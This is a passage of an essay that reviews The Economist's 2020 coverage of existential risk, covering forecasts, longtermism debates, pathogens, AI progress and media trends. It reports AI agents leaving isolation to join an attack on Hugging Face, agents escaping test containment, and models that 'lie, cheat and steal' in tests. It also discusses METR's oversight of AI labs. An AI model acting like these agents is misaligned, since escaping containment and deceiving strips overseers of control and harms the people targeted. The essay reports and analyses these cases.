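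Nobody has a track record of forecasting a century ahead, so there is no good way to choose between these estimates. Most of them still support the case for action. The superforecasters' 0.38%, applied to 7.8bn people, gives about 30m expected deaths. A risk of one in a million would be too low to support that case, because the expected toll would be 7,800, fewer people than die on the world's roads in three days.

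Even then, longtermists can defend the case by counting future people. The essayist Jim Holt (2021) objects to this in *The power of catastrophic thinking*, arguing that the moral theories behind the field often lead to preposterous conclusions. One low estimate of the number of people who could live on the Earth in future is 10^16. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth 10^16 × 10^−9, or 10m lives, so a government could justify letting 9m people die to achieve it. Holt proposes instead that we should care about humanity's future because the value of our own lives depends on it.

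Ord partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that people in his field had too often talked in a "mathsy" way about minute probabilities of saving vast numbers of lives, and that nobody needs to. One in six is the risk in a round of Russian roulette, and people do not need an exotic moral theory to object to that. This is a good answer if his estimate is roughly right, but it depends on the numbers that Harford distrusts.

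Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the values behind the field in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that its most influential works, including *The Precipice*, rest on three uncommon beliefs: that it would be good for humans to develop into something beyond human, that the best world is the one with the greatest total happiness, and that the far future should dominate decisions now. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief.

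Definitions of existential catastrophe can have strange results. Under the one devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the institute where Ord worked, both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would qualify. Ord's definition does not mention technology, but applying it still requires somebody to decide what humanity's "potential" is.

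Ord answers that people of almost any outlook would hate to see everything they value destroyed. Cremer and Kemp reply that this explains why different moral theories oppose extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism. That seems right, but it does little to weaken The Economist's argument, which asked readers only to oppose extinction and other disasters. Cremer and Kemp also call the academic study of extinction "commendable and overdue". Their warning that it could lead to harmful policies resembles Sunstein's objection to Cheney's 1% rule.

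### Engineered pathogens

In its briefing, The Economist was fairly optimistic about detecting engineered diseases. Intelligence agencies could look for people making weapons, and the monitoring that finds new natural diseases would find artificial ones too. Doctors might then respond with "platform" therapies, which they can adapt to different diseases.

Covid-19 soon showed that adaptable medicine could work. Ord recalled in 2024 that experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one, including the first mRNA vaccines. Monitoring has also become more promising. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal an unknown pathogen, natural or engineered, before anyone has symptoms. Intelligence agencies probably have a harder job now. Ord worries that AI language models will help less skilled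 people make dangerous pathogens, which would give the agencies many more people to watch.

### The stamp-collection comparison

In its 2020 briefing, The Economist wrote that AI systems were worrying only if people used them in worrying ways, and were in themselves "no more dangerous, or sentient, than stamp collections", though it added that this might change. It had been more dismissive two weeks earlier, when Cross wrote that fears for humanity's survival "seem overblown" in *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in*, the introduction to a Technology Quarterly (one of the paper's long special reports) on AI.

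The comparison was a fair description of the systems of 2020. Cross called them powerful pattern-recognition tools that struggled with reasoning and could go badly wrong when they encountered anything unexpected. Cross's prediction that, without another breakthrough, chatbots' "shallow appearance of understanding" would limit their usefulness has aged badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models were rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

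Ord found it somewhat reassuring in 2024 that language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that act by themselves to reach a goal. But he expected people to build agents out of them, and they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, although nobody had asked them to. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

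A break-in is far from a catastrophe. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Human misuse, the danger that The Economist did recognise in 2020, also remains. A Lancet study named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats of extinction this century, though it considered both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

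### When AI might overtake people

The Economist also wrote that experts disagreed widely about when AI would give humans "a real run for their money", and illustrated this with a chart. The chart's data probably came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049.

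The Economist was right that nobody really knew. Another survey in late 2019 found no significant difference overall, but researchers who had also answered the earlier survey moved their own forecast from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests neither date deserves much trust.

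More recent forecasts have addressed narrower questions and given much nearer dates. In spring 2026, forecasters estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They still disagree about the date, but most expect it fairly soon, and that kind of uncertainty is a reason for governments to start preparing now.

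### Whether outsiders can monitor the field

The Economist took comfort from the "open academic culture" of AI and synthetic biology, which made monitoring both plausible. This was reasonable for AI in 2020, when leading companies published much of their research. The argument was weaker for biology, because armies have run secret weapons programmes, as Japan's did in the second world war.

AI research has since become much more closed. Ord observed in 2024 that the once academic laboratories had come to depend on large companies for computing power, and that those companies wanted products quickly and more control over the research. Outsiders can still examine this work, but only if the companies agree. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risks from their internal AI agents.

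METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

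Anthropic's reason for keeping the information confidential was that it could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it would have made AI both easier to monitor and more dangerous, a conflict The Economist did not consider in 2020. Private access avoids some of the danger, since METR could see the evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it, but the public then has to trust METR's judgment and Anthropic's willingness to give it access.

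## Existential risk in the press before and after the articles

The mainstream press was already covering existential risk when The Economist published its articles in June 2020. British newspapers had been writing about it since at least 2007, and Ord's book had attracted national coverage that spring. The steepest growth in coverage came after the release of ChatGPT and concerned AI, the hazard The Economist had been least concerned about.

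### Coverage before June 2020

The Economist had long written about asteroids. In its 2020 leader, it recalled that it had told the world to watch the skies in 1993, when nobody was bothering to look. Its reasoning then was much the same as in 2020. A large impact was very unlikely, but it could ruin several years of harvests, so looking made "actuarial sense". The Economist returned to the subject in *Dealing with asteroid strikes* (2013), after an asteroid exploded over Russia on the same day that a larger one passed 27,700km from the Earth.

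The Economist was less worried about AI. Its May 2015 briefing, *Rise of the machines*, described Bostrom's idea of existential risk and the new Cambridge centre, CSER, but called the fear of AI excessive. It argued that an image classifier has no goals and is no more conscious than a spreadsheet. It advised readers to ignore the threat of computers taking over the world and check that computers were not about to take their jobs. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, objected that this said little about future machines. Chace was right, and the 2020 comparison with stamp collections had the same weakness.

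Other newspapers covered the fears more. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both subjects, about 200 of them in British newspapers. She thinks the founding of CSER in 2012 put existential risk "on the media map", though some tabloids called CSER the centre for Terminator studies. Warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk followed, and coverage increased from about 2017. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) found that the share of New York Times articles about AI that raised the fear of losing control of it had more than tripled since the 1980s.

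The advice to governments was not new either. In November 2019 Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers, urged all governments to put more effort into understanding extreme risks and to act before a catastrophe forced them to. Seven months later, The Economist interviewed Haydn Belfield and other CSER researchers.

Ord had made his case in a long essay in the Guardian, *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020), on 6 March, the day after his book came out. That spring Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* gave American readers his one-in-six estimate and his explanation of why countries had been unprepared. He said people learn by trial and error, but only while they still feel the sting of the last error, which may last a couple of election cycles. The Economist's briefing gave much the same explanation in June.

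### How readers responded

CSER featured the articles in its June 2020 newsletter and on its website. The Living Library, a digest of writing about governance, reposted the start of the leader. One effective altruist praised the briefing online as positive, easy to understand and valuable because The Economist is well respected, but thought it was too concerned with solar storms when there were higher priorities. That complaint is fair if one accepts Ord's ranking, but less so given that The Economist was mostly writing about disasters that fall short of extinction.

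All three responses came from people who already had a professional or personal interest in such subjects, so they are poor evidence of how the articles affected anyone else. Nobody seems to have measured the articles' influence on the public, other journalists or policy. America's Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act came two years later, but the timing alone does not show that the articles influenced it. By May 2026 an Australian minister was lecturing on the economics of extinction, but by then he could have encountered the idea in many places.

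Similar articles kept appearing. In August 2020 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the first step against catastrophic risks was to acknowledge them as real. He thought the state could then steer markets away from them, as carbon pricing and subsidies had helped to make renewable energy competitive. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) covered a report on extreme risks by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit. Ord had led work on the report. His own efforts are therefore another explanation for the spread of the idea, and The Economist was partly reporting on those efforts.

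The closest thing to a measurement of the effect of such coverage concerns a later Economist item, *How to stop AI going rogue*. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested it and six other pieces of media on American volunteers, with 50 people for each. The Economist's item did best on the main measure. Afterwards 52% of its group showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause of human extinction, and average concern rose by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

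This suggests that a trusted paper can change readers' minds, at least for a few minutes. But with 50 people, the margin of error on 52% is about 14 percentage points either way, so The Economist's lead over CNN, CNBC and one of the Time articles, all at 48%, is too small to be meaningful. The researchers did not include a group that saw an unrelated item or check whether the effect lasted.

### What explains the growth in coverage

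The best long-run count comes from two scholars writing for The Conversation. They collected articles published between 1980 and 2023 in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After they removed articles about religion and entertainment, 9,380 articles mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war dominated until the end of the cold war, and climate change dominated the 2010s. After covid-19 arrived, the papers ran almost three times as many articles linking disease to apocalypse in four years as in the previous decade.

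Covid-19 is a much simpler explanation for that rise than anything The Economist published, and it also explains why the editors wanted the articles. The counts cannot rule out a small extra effect from the articles, because the articles appeared in the middle of the pandemic.

The same three papers hardly connected AI with apocalypse before 2016, but in 2023, for the first time, they made that connection more often for AI than for nuclear weapons. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles about AI risk grew from 0.31% of The Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. Those articles cover every kind of AI risk, so the figures do not show how much of the growth came from articles about extinction.

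*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found that the share of articles containing the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. References to "AI risks" that didn't explain what the risks were also became more common.

Journalists then had two open letters to report on. In March 2023 more than a thousand people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, avoided the phrase "existential risk" because it "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people", according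 to an article excerpted by The Living Library.

While preparing an issue on AI, the magazine Asterisk, which is close to effective altruism, expected to have to persuade outsiders to take the subject seriously. Its editors recalled in *Why Worry?*, published in June 2023, that they had still expected this in January. Within months, the subject was on the cover of Time and Britain's prime minister was talking about it. The editors' expectation suggests that The Economist had not made the subject mainstream in 2020.

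Coverage surged again in 2026. In September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, all called for slower development within about a week of each other. By then reporters also had actual incidents to write about, such as the attack on Hugging Face. These events probably explain the 2026 coverage better than an article from six years earlier does.

### The Economist's later view of AI

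The Economist changed its view of AI as the systems improved. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, in a leader called *Artificial intelligence’s new frontier*, it described large models as "a new form of creative, non-human intelligence" and said that nobody knew where their limits lay.

In April 2023 The Economist published the leader "How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence". It said that the nightmare scenarios should not be dismissed but involved a lot of guesswork. It opposed a pause in AI development as excessive and unenforceable. Instead, it wanted governments to carry out inspections and make companies disclose how they train and monitor their systems. It also suggested an international laboratory, modelled on the particle-physics centre CERN, to watch for existential risk. This was still close to its approach in 2020, when it asked governments to monitor hazards and plan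 for them.

By July 2025 *The Economist* was reporting that AI companies were not being careful enough. *AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* explained that each firm expected its rivals to press ahead if it slowed down, so none slowed down. The article described tests in which the strongest models would "lie, cheat and steal" to achieve their goals, although it noted that researchers usually had to provoke such behaviour deliberately. It also gave an example of forecasts that were too cautious. The median biologist expected AI to match a top team of virologists in 2030 and the median forecaster expected it in 2034, but an existing model turned out to perform at that level already. The article did not set out a policy for governments.

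The Economist's editorials of 2026 did propose policies. *America wakes up to AI’s dangerous power* (2026) appeared on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected firms. The Economist said that leaving the industry alone was no longer politically tenable or strategically wise. It sketched a scheme in which trusted users would get powerful models first, and the government could require certification from industry-led testing bodies before a wider release. It also wanted international co-operation, starting with China.

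The Economist acknowledged that limited release would strengthen the biggest AI companies and leave other firms less well defended, and that the scheme offered no good way to deal with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

Three weeks later, in *The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists* (2026), The Economist went further and said governments must limit access to systems that might enable bioterrorism until scientists find better safeguards. It cited a study in which 90% of novices got answers about virology from models that should have refused. It also wanted suppliers to restrict services such as DNA synthesis to established researchers, but did not think this would be enough, because "the state cannot monitor every Petri dish".

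In 2026 The Economist reversed two positions from its 2020 briefing, which had been fairly optimistic about defences against engineered pathogens and had welcomed the openness of AI research. The release of open models was now one of its main worries, because nobody can recall them. It also now based its argument on the risk of extinction, writing that one engineered virus might kill billions, so humanity would have no room to learn from its mistakes. Axios had ended its 2020 article on Ord's book with much the same warning.

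In September 2026 The Economist took up the executives' calls for a slowdown. Its podcast *The end of the world is AI?* discussed whether a pause was possible, and the accompanying article argued that AI could be made safer but that agreeing to do so might be impossible. The Economist had opposed a pause in 2023, partly because the danger was so speculative. By 2026 it saw the main obstacle as getting rivals to agree, a problem it had also described in July 2025.

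### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many critics think this kind of coverage does harm. In June 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also argues that stories about an AI takeover draw attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power in a few companies.

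In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) is suspicious of the timing of tech executives' warnings, which came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harms AI already does.

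The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, answered Nature with a rule he called "big bang, low bar", which holds that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) offered commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10m per flight. He thought the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone should be lower still.

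Price's rule is close to The Economist's reasoning in 2020. He discusses the objection that anyone could demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster, and replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it does not settle how much attention the risk should get, which was Nature's main complaint.

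Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in America and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

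The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, the stories lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and the effect disappeared in the third, larger experiment.

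These experiments are good evidence about readers, but the critics also worry about editors and politicians, whose time is more limited. In the news, extinction has not displaced much coverage of other harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the AI harms covered in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk came fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental risk. Societal harms came first, followed by legal ones.

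The record in politics is more mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. At the AI safety summit Britain held a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk related to existential risk. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

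Suspicion about industry's motives is strongest when it comes to remedies. A company can benefit from a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, even if the danger is real. For example, the leader in which The Economist sketched its scheme in April 2026 listed the chance to charge higher prices among the advantages for the big model-builders. Journalists can tell readers where a warning comes from. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticises reporters in 2023 for often failing to mention the influence of effective altruism and the related rationalist movement. The Economist's 2020 briefing did better by identifying Ord as a founder of effective altruism and explaining why the movement cares so much about the distant future.
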